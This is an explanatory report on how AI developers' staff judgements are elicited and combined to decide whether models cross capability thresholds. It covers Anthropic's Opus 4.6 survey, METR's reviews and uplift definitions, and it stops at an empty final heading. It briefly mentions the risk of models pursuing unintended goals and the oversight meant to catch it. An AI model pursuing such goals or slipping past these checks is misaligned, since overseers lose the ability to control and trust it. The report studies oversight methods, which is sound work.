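# Eliciting and aggregating probability judgements from AI developers about capability thresholds

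## What are AI developers asked, and why ask them?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability, known as a capability threshold. Someone then has to judge whether a model has reached it, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has asked its own technical staff. Before it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it asked some of them whether the model, with modest extra tooling, could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months.

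Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the safety document that accompanied the release, defines the threshold behind the question: a model reaches it once it can "fully automate" the job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. A "yes" mattered because, under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had found and reduced the risks of such a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend. The question specified a model, a job, a period of three months and a probability (over 50%), and it allowed for better "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Changing any one of these could change a developer's answer.

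### Has it happened, or when will it?

Some threshold questions are about whether an existing model has crossed the threshold, and others are about when some model will. Anthropic's question has a three-month window, but it is mostly about what an existing model can already do when skilled people use it, because the model stays the same over those months and only the tools around it improve. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who collected computer scientists' judgements of AI for the OECD, describe that kind of work as "not primarily a forecasting task". They wanted their experts to agree because they thought that what computers can do today ought to be knowable.

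To say when a threshold will be crossed, a developer has to predict models that nobody has trained yet, along with the money, chips and company decisions that will shape them. Anthropic made a loose prediction of this sort, without a date or a numerical probability, when it wrote that it expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

The two kinds of question also differ in how people learn the right answer. Crossing the threshold settles a date question, if people can agree on what counts as crossing. A question about the present may never get settled, because the company replaces the model within months and nobody checks whether the old one could have done the job with better tools. This makes it hard to score developers on the question that companies most need answered.

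### Why tests leave the question open

Anthropic designed its automated tests of research skill mainly to rule out that a model has reached the threshold. A model that fails at tasks a junior researcher can do clearly cannot replace that researcher. Passing is much weaker evidence that it can, because the test tasks are short and self-contained and the job is neither.

Opus 4.6 passed most of them. One task was to speed up a piece of low-level code, and Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a person about 40 hours. The model reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold. It scored 0.61 on a set of small research projects, and Anthropic would have felt confident in ruling the threshold out if the score had been below 0.60. But Anthropic also looked at how its employees were using the model and found a significant number of real tasks that it failed and that entry-level researchers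 would have found straightforward.

Researchers call a test saturated when models score so high that the result no longer separates one level of ability from the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimates that leading benchmarks usually last less than two years. Anthropic's own tests also became saturated, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September, explains that the company no longer ran the older ones. It has since built a harder test, CoBench, which gives a model a snapshot of the company's past code, logs and messages and asks it to find the causes of faults that engineers later solved. Anthropic's staff judge that a model able to replace the company's research staff would score at least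 85%.

Better tests would not completely remove the difficulty, because companies write their thresholds in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a change to the threshold for automated AI research. In the version Anthropic applied in September, a model crosses the threshold if it could fully substitute for all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably lie in automation. No test directly measures "fully substitute", so people have to decide what the phrase covers, how fast is dramatic (Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of pace) and whether AI was the cause. Baret and colleagues turned to experts for a similar reason. The existing tests measured narrow tasks, and nobody had combined them into measures of the broad abilities that policy makers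 ask about.

Staff also see models that outsiders cannot. Anthropic said the most important factor in the September decision was that its employees had used the new model in their daily research before release, and it did not seem close to replacing them. The August report had covered two other models that the company does not plan to release. Outsiders depend on what the company chooses to show them. When the nonprofit evaluator METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, the company supplied test scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers, according to a post by co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

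However, access to evidence does not make someone good at turning it into a probability. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) doubts that employees give well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on their work. These doubts came from METR's own trials of developer productivity, and were strongest about employees' judgements of the upper limits of models they had barely used.

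### Probabilities, quantile reports and calibration

METR also objected to the answer options in the Opus 4.6 survey. The lowest, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%, so a developer who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Asking for a probability would show the difference.

A single number is not enough to express a developer's judgement about when a threshold will be crossed. She might instead say that there is a 10% chance of some model crossing it within six months, a 50% chance within two years and a 90% chance within eight. This is called a quantile report. Each date and its probability give a point on her cumulative distribution, F(t), which is the probability that the crossing has happened by time t. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, describe two ways of finding such points.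 The questioner can fix the probability and ask for the value ("by what date is it as likely as not?") or fix the value and ask for the probability ("how likely is it by the end of 2027?").

Forecasters often put dates on a logarithmic scale, using the logarithm of the waiting time from today. Waiting times cannot fall below zero but can run to decades, so a realistic distribution usually has a long tail of late dates. Errors also tend to grow with distance. Confusing one year with two is about as bad as confusing ten with twenty, and on a logarithmic scale the two mistakes are the same size. The developer's three dates are six months, two years and eight years away. Each wait is four times the one before, so their logarithms are evenly spaced and a forecaster can fit an ordinary bell curve to them. Her median is still two years, but the mean waiting time under that curve is about 3.6 years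 because the long tail raises it. Anyone who averages dates should say which scale they used, because the average of one year and sixteen years is eight and a half years on the plain scale and four on the logarithmic scale.

The logarithmic scale cannot represent a crossing that has already happened. If a developer sees a 10% chance that an existing model has crossed the line, the forecaster has to set that 10% aside and spread only the other 90% over future dates. The probability that the crossing has happened by time t is then F(t) = p + (1 − p) × G(t), where p is the chance that it has already happened and G is the curve for future dates, assuming it has not. If p is 10% and G reaches 50% at two years, F is 55% at two years. The question about the present gives p, where the curve starts, and the question about dates gives G, which determines its shape. Any chance that no model ever crosses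 the line also has to be set aside, so that the curve levels off below 100%.

A developer is calibrated if about one in five of the events she gives a 20% chance happen. Likewise, when she names dates by which events have a 10% chance of happening, about one in ten should happen by those dates. Experts in many fields are not this well calibrated. Falconer and colleagues cite research in which as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the true value. Giving intervals that are too narrow is usually called overconfidence. But good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If a fifth of the events in a field happen, someone who answers 20% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but her answers don't show which events are more likely than others.

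### What one report does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster, such as a safety official at the company or an outside analyst, believes from tests and past trends that there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. This belief is the forecaster's prior. A developer then reports that the model has probably crossed. To use her report, the forecaster has to estimate how often developers would say this if the model had crossed, and how often they would say it if the model had not. Say these two likelihoods are 60% and 15%.

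Bayes' rule, as Falconer and colleagues write it, makes the updated probability, called the posterior, proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood. Writing the rule once for "crossed" (C) and once for "not crossed", then dividing the first by the second, cancels the unknown constant and leaves the odds form, in which r stands for the report:

P(C | r) / P(not C | r) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(r | C) / P(r | not C)]

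The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, so the posterior odds are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. If the developer had said that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, the ratio would have been 40/85 and the forecast would have dropped to about 5%.

The forecaster still ends at 31% even if the developer privately puts the chance at 70%. The developer's confidence affects the forecast only to the extent that developers make such claims more often when they are true than when they are false. If developers made them equally often in both cases, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the forecast would not change.

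A forecaster who already holds a view on a threshold can treat a developer's answer as a measurement and use it to update that view. Statisticians more often use the expert's answers as the prior and then update it with measurements, as in the work that Falconer and colleagues review.

### From many reports to one forecast

An organiser can combine several developers' forecasts into one in two ways. The first is to apply a pooling rule, a fixed formula such as the mean or median. If three developers say 10%, 20% and 60%, the mean is 30% and the median is 20%. Baret and colleagues call this mathematical aggregation and note that the organiser can weight everyone equally or give more weight to people who did well on questions with known answers. The second, which they call behavioural aggregation, is to have the experts talk until they reach a common view. Discussion lets people defer to whoever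 knows most, but it can produce groupthink if it is badly run.

The other method treats each report as data and applies Bayes' rule to all of them, which can give a very different result from averaging. Suppose three developers each put the chance at 70%, and each report has the likelihood ratio of 4 from the example above. The average is 70%, whatever the forecaster believed before. Under Bayes' rule, if the developers err independently, the ratios multiply to 64 and a forecaster who started at 10% moves to 88%. If all three rely on the same demonstration and would all be wrong together, the second and third reports add nothing, and the forecaster moves only to 31%. Colleagues who use the same model and tools and talk to each other regularly probably fall between these two cases.

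The second route can correct for bias and shared mistakes, but someone has to supply the likelihoods. A record of each expert's past estimates would help, and Falconer and colleagues point out that the correction is impossible without one. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasting of advanced AI has no body of resolved forecasts to calibrate against, so the likelihoods of 60% and 15% would in practice be guesses. A plain average needs no such guesses, but it also makes strong assumptions, since it doesn't correct for bias and gives the best-informed expert the same weight as the worst-informed.

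### Who counts as developer staff

Developer staff are employees of companies that build frontier AI models. They include research scientists, engineers, and the people who keep the computing systems running. The term excludes academic AI researchers and professional forecasters.

The distinction between AI developers and other AI researchers matters because most published surveys sample AI researchers in general. The best-known series, led by Katja Grace, surveys researchers who have published AI papers. Its latest median date for machines that outperform humans at every task is 2047, according to Sarma and colleagues, who also note that some leaders of frontier companies expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years. The survey's stricter definition explains part of that gap. The rest could reflect what insiders have seen, what they hope for, or the kind of person who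 joins such a company. The OECD project also drew on computer scientists, and Baret and colleagues built their longer list of about 170 names from recommendations, laboratory web pages and conference attendance.

Surveys like these can show how experts go wrong about AI, but they are weaker evidence about people who work with unreleased models every day and have a stake in their company's success. A forecaster also cannot assume that such people agree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

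## How have AI companies used staff judgements in threshold decisions?

Anthropic used a staff survey to judge whether Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was below its threshold for automated research. The model would count as below the threshold if a majority of the employees surveyed thought it could not do a junior researcher's job and a majority also put their uplift below threefold. Uplift is how much more productive AI makes a worker, and estimates of it depend heavily on how the question defines the comparison.

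Heavy users reported a median uplift of about twofold, but a few very high answers raised the mean to more than threefold. A majority rule is unaffected by how high those answers are, so the result stayed below the threshold. The same answers would have exceeded it under a rule based on the mean. The other half of the rule was just as lenient, since a model could pass even if almost half of the staff believed that it could do the job. Even a quarter would be a serious warning, because the staff know what the job involves.

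### The Opus 4.6 survey

Three months later, Anthropic relied more on the survey because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests. According to METR, Anthropic based its judgement mainly on the answers of 16 staff members.

The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 stands for AI Safety Level 4, a stricter tier of safeguards in Anthropic's policy. Respondents read in the first line that their answers were one of the main inputs on ruling ASL-4 in or out. The crucial question, on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, appeared in a table of capabilities that such a researcher would have but "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

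Eleven people chose the lowest answer, "unlikely" (below a 50% chance), and five chose a higher one. Anthropic messaged those five directly and concluded that some had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, while others lowered their assessment of the model on reflection. Its risk report, which argues that the danger from its models is low, then stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Anthropic added that it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous" in future.

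One of the five never directly answered the follow-up question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but the person's view of the actual threshold is still unknown. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

The share of respondents giving the model at least an even chance fell from five in sixteen to none in fifteen, entirely because of the follow-ups. Some of those corrections were probably right, since the question combined a job, a period and an assumption about better tools, and a busy person could easily misread it. But people can misread a question in either direction, and Anthropic checked only the answers that implied higher risk.

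To take a made-up example, suppose that four of sixteen people think the model will probably meet the threshold, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong side. Three of the four tick "likely", and so do three of the other twelve. The organiser talks to all six, finds the three mistakes and reports three believers. This misses the fourth believer, who ticked "unlikely" by mistake and whom nobody asked about it. Also checking a random sample of the "unlikely" answers would have given the organiser a chance of finding her.

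### METR's review

METR began its official review of the risk report on 6 March 2026. Anthropic gave it the list of survey questions, summaries of the five follow-up conversations and some results from internal monitoring of the pace of research. METR never saw the conversations themselves. Under their agreement, Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing. METR could grade each objection as minor, significant or critical, and it graded none as critical, which would have meant that the problem would probably change the report's main conclusion.

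Two of the significant objections were to the survey. Its lowest answer was too broad, as the previous section explained, and METR doubted that developers can judge how AI affects their own work. In an early METR trial, since updated (METR, 2026), experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, and METR found that self-reported speedups can be quite unreliable.

METR rated three further problems with the survey as minor. The sample was small, at sixteen people. The title and the phrase about capabilities "we don't expect to see" could have nudged staff towards understating the model's capabilities. The follow-ups could have had a similar effect, because an employee may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form, though METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Any bias from the wording and the follow-ups would be small but in the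 same direction, so a larger sample would not cancel it out.

The other significant objections were to the argument Anthropic built on the survey. The company treated AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields, reasoning that a model that cannot automate AI research presumably cannot automate research on weapons or hacking either. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing AI's progress in each field.

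METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, dangerous capabilities could arrive much sooner. A survey about replacing an entry-level researcher might miss this speed-up completely, because sixteen honest and well-calibrated people could all answer "no" while the company's research was already moving at several times its old pace.

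The original review raised two more objections. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, a problem it graded as significant. The risk report had also left out the word "modest" when describing the improved scaffolding, which made the survey result look slightly stronger than it was. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and updated its review on that assumption.

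Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, mostly because of other evidence. METR had measured the model's abilities itself, and by then the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it. If METR had had only the original risk report, it would probably have disagreed.

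Some of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model in February. A reviewer in April could be reassured by months of uneventful public use, but before release a company has only its tests, its staff's experience and whatever outside evaluators can do in the time they get. Because the tests were saturated, Anthropic relied mostly on the survey.

METR recommended adding an answer option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people give any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording and a description of what access each respondent had to the model and for how long. It suggested tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of training methods and how much the company spends on each input to research.

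### Why "below 50%" does not mean low risk

How small a probability has to be before a company can ignore it depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, L the loss if it has and the company takes no precaution, and C the cost of the precaution. Without the precaution the expected loss is p × L. If the precaution prevents the whole loss, the company pays C and nothing more. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

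p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

Suppose that extra safeguards cost $20 million and that failing to notice a model had crossed the threshold would cost $1 billion, so C/L is 2%. A developer who thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has crossed it expects a loss of $10 million without the safeguards, so they are not worth buying. A developer who says 45% expects a loss of $450 million, more than twenty times the cost of the safeguards. Both would have ticked the same box on Anthropic's form. Fifty per cent is the right dividing line only if the loss is twice the cost of preventing it.

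Taking a majority vote makes the problem worse. Suppose twelve of sixteen developers put the chance at 5% and the other four put it at 60%. The twelve would answer "below 50%", so a majority rule would clear the model. Yet the average of all sixteen estimates is about 19%, which implies an expected loss of nearly $190 million. The vote gives the wrong decision whichever group is right, because even 5% is above the 2% line.

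Most precautions prevent only part of the loss. If one prevents a fraction e of it, the dividing line becomes C/(e × L). In this example, a half-effective safeguard is worth adopting when the probability is above 4%, which is still far below 50%.

The precaution for Opus 4.6 also took fairly little effort. Anthropic had said that its risk reports would need to be more comprehensive if it became less confident that the model fell short of the threshold. Much of C was therefore staff time spent investigating the risks and writing them up, and L was the harm from a model with dangerous abilities that nobody had examined properly. The ratio of C to L could easily be below 1%. If it were 0.1%, even METR's proposed "very unlikely" box would be too broad, because it would group a developer whose estimate was 0.9% with one whose estimate was 0.01%. Letting people give any percentage avoids this,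 but requires them to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

L also depends on whose losses are counted. The company pays the whole cost of the safeguards, while much of the harm from a missed threshold would fall on other people. A company that counted only its own losses would set the line too high from the public's point of view. This is a reason to publish the probabilities, so that outsiders who value the losses differently can apply their own line.

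### From replacing researchers to doubling the pace

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was also asking how much AI had sped up its research as a whole. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor what happens inside its AI development before it reaches that threshold.

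A threshold based on the pace of progress addresses one of METR's objections, since the pace can double while people still do part of the work. It's also something the company can measure. But the August risk report showed that such a threshold doesn't remove the problem with the 50% box.

In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

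If a model's estimated capability is just below a threshold, the chance that it has crossed the threshold is not much less than 50%. Reporting that estimate as "not yet" again treats 50% as the cutoff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

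System cards published in the following weeks also gave estimates of acceleration. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5-fold or more and the card for Haiku 5.5 at about 1.7-fold. These estimates are much closer to the twofold threshold than the staff survey had suggested in February.

### METR's November assessment

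METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its second publication that day, was much larger. A small team spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speedup came from AI and what might slow it down. The assessment covered only Anthropic, so it does not check how OpenAI or Google DeepMind use their own staff's judgements.

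METR's team saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, team-by-team surveys of uplift, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Two of the company's specialists in measuring research speed met the team often, collected data and commented on its analysis. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

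METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

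METR's central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most members of the team held this view, but they disagreed among themselves and remained very uncertain. Because so much of the evidence has been removed, readers have to treat the estimate partly as the judgement of experts who have seen data they cannot share.

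The main evidence that METR could publish comes from an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If a forecaster reads that interval as a rough bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above two is between a third and two fifths. In the earlier example, the safeguards were worth buying at a 2% chance of having crossed the threshold, so a company that waited until it had more likely than not crossed it would wait far too long.

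That calculation covers only the statistical error in one analysis, and other reasonable analyses give quite different answers. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR handled the benchmarks, and 1.4 when it included models from other companies. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration.

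The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's real-world usefulness improved.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speedup. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it, although other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. If only the part due to AI counted towards the threshold, a twofold speedup would count as about 1.8-fold. AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work and it was not confident in this finding.

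### Why METR gave little weight to the twelvefold polls

Staff at Anthropic reported a much larger effect. In informal internal polls on Slack, users of the company's most capable unreleased model estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) adds that this was double the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

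The reported numbers had risen over the year, from a median of about twofold for Opus 4.5 to roughly fourfold for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, sixfold for Mythos 5 and twelvefold in October. These figures are not directly comparable, because the groups of people and probably the questions differed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the question behind the fourfold figure and to disclose how long people had spent answering it. It also asked what Anthropic itself believed, and suggested leaving such surveys out of system cards if the company did not think they meant much.

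Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the twelvefold answers very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company.

The second reason would hold even if every answer were accurate. In a 100-day research project, staff might spend 55 days writing code and analysing results, and 45 waiting for experiments to run on the company's computers. If AI made the first part twelve times faster, it would take about four and a half days, but the waiting would still take 45. The project would then take about 50 days, so the company would move twice as fast although its staff worked twelve times as fast. AI that made two thirds of the project four times faster would also double the company's speed.

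The same arithmetic shows why a large rise in self-reported uplift may come with only a small rise in the company's pace. If the speedup on those 55 days goes from sixfold to twelvefold, the project shortens from about 54 days to about 50. Staff would report that their productivity had doubled, but the company's pace would increase by only 9%. To forecast that pace from a poll, a forecaster also needs information the poll doesn't collect about which parts of the work AI helps with and which steps hold up the rest.

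The polls were still somewhat useful as a sign of direction. METR found that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, though the individual numbers were hard to interpret. Some outsiders had expected much less. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. A forecaster who ignored the staff reports completely would also have been wrong, by underestimating the speedup.

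### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded for the company on the day METR published. He is also its responsible scaling officer, so his job covers the safety policy that contains the threshold. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but it was hard to say exactly how much. By his summary, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could by default increase further.

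McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This argument has some force for technical methods, but it is weaker for survey questions, answer options and counts of who chose what, since these reveal little about how to train a model and would help outsiders judge how much weight to give the staff's answers.

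He did not say whether the company had crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and the company's policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

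## How should the question be put, and how can candid answers be encouraged?

Anthropic's staff said in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but outsiders could not tell what the number measured. In a Redwood Research post about that figure, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes four meanings of "uplift", and a developer could honestly give a very different answer for each.

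### Four meanings of uplift

Greenblatt prefers to measure serial labour acceleration. This is how many times faster all of a company's technical employees would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, for the company to be just as happy if they stopped using AI. If the answer is four, AI is worth as much to the company as having those employees do four hours' work in every hour.

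Parallel labour acceleration is the factor by which the company would have to multiply its staff, keeping the same mix of skills and knowledge, to be as well off without AI as it is with it. Greenblatt considers multiplying staff much less useful than multiplying speed by the same factor. Four people cannot finish a chain of experiments four times sooner if each experiment depends on the one before.

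The speed-up of current work is how much longer the company would have taken to do last week's work without AI. People also quote the share of work AI does, such as the fraction of code it writes. That share is hard to convert into any of the other measures.

Suppose an engineer spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on essential work that would have taken 40 hours without AI. In the other ten hours she has AI build charts and small tools that would have taken her 120 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 160 hours without AI, so the speed-up of current work is fourfold. She could also say that AI did three quarters of the work. But without AI she would never have built most of the charts and tools. If all of them together were worth only ten hours of her ordinary work to the company, she produced 50 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, and her serial labour acceleration is 1.25.

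Greenblatt himself guessed, with low confidence, that the serial labour acceleration from Mythos Preview was about 1.55 times. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 times than four times. If he came to believe the true acceleration was fourfold, his median forecast for what he calls an Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

To get from faster staff to faster AI progress, he uses a rough formula:

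pace of research = s^0.55 × c^0.45

Here s is the serial labour acceleration and c is the growth in computing power for experiments. If c stays at 1, a fourfold s makes research about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. Reaching Anthropic's twofold threshold would require an s of about 5.3.

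The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for staff speed, and as the exponent rises across that range, the required acceleration falls from about 21-fold to 3.7-fold. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40-fold. Greenblatt thought this estimate was reasonable only if the survey had mostly captured a general impression of usefulness.

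An organiser therefore has to choose a quantity that the forecast needs and that staff can judge. Employees can probably remember last week's tasks better than they can imagine their company without AI. The organiser could ask what they did, how long it took and which tasks they would have dropped without AI, then have an analyst convert the answers into the estimate the forecast needs. Greenblatt suggests something similar, and would rather survey employees who understand the definitions and take an interest in forecasting than an unbiased sample. These employees would be less likely to misread the questions, but they may share an outlook, so it would be sensible to survey a random sample as well and report the two groups separately.

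### Wording a threshold question

A threshold question needs the same care. It should specify the model, the tools that staff may add, the job, the standard of work, the cost and the period. It should also say who would judge the result if the company ran a trial. For example:

"Suppose the company gave this model a newly hired researcher's work for three months, with any tools the company's engineers could build in that time, at a cost no higher than the researcher's salary. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that three named reviewers would rate the results at least as good as a typical new researcher's?"

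The company may never run this trial, but describing it makes staff think about the same event. The wording is also neutral, unlike the wording in the Opus 4.6 survey, which mentioned capabilities that the company did not expect to see.

Questions can also be based on a public measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) estimated when an AI model would succeed, by METR's measure, at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2028. METR's published results can settle this question, although success on these tasks would not mean that a model could do a researcher's job.

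Developers can also be asked how likely it is that a model has crossed the threshold, given each possible test result. Suppose a developer thinks a model has an 80% chance of passing a test. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it has crossed the threshold if it passes, and a 2% chance if it fails. Her overall probability is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 24%. Asking for these estimates separately shows whether two developers disagree about how the model will perform on the test or about what the result implies.

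### Tasks or jobs, years or probabilities

The best evidence on how wording changes AI forecasts comes from AI Impacts, the research group behind Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers in general. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the October 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a survey that asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. These sound like almost the same event, yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The organisers do not know why. The occupation group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, while only the task group had to assume that science would continue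 without major disruption. People may also think of a job as more than the tasks in it. A company could see a similar gap if it asked some staff whether a model can do a junior researcher's tasks and others whether it can replace the researcher.

The format of the answer mattered too. Half of the respondents received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years until the milestone would be that likely. The other half received numbers of years and gave the probability of the milestone happening by then. Each person saw only one format throughout the survey. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers about machines that can do every task, before any curve fitting:

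| Probability given | Median wait in reply | Wait given | Median probability in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

People who chose the years gave a 50% chance within 20 years, while people who chose the probabilities did not reach 50% until 40 years. In Grace and colleagues' fitted curves, the waits were 17 and 34 years, still a ratio of two to one. They found an effect in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. People were randomly assigned to a format, so differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain the effect.

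The effect was also large for single jobs. Respondents who were asked for the probability that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Adamczewski found that among those who were asked for the year when the probability would reach 50%, 2043 was at the 85th percentile, later than most answers.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 50% date for all tasks had moved from 2047 to 2042, while the date for all occupations was 2098, still 56 years later. The organisers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% responded. They think staff of frontier companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile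 its list. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so they are weak evidence of what researchers thought after using the models of 2026.

An organiser with only a few developers can ask each of them in both formats. The developer in the first section gave 10%, 50% and 90% dates of six months, two years and eight years, which imply roughly a 26% chance within one year. If she says 10% when asked about one year directly, the organiser can show her the conflict and ask which answer she believes. If she cannot decide, her forecast should be wide enough to include both.

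Wording does not always change answers much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods points out that four differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction got similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5% for three and 10% for the fourth. But all four used percentages, and the scale itself can greatly change estimates of small probabilities. In research by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's median estimate of existential risk was 5% in one version of a question and about 1 in 15 million in another that used odds and gave examples of rare events. A company that needs to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance should try both percentages and odds on its staff before relying on either.

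### Confusing a share of votes with a probability

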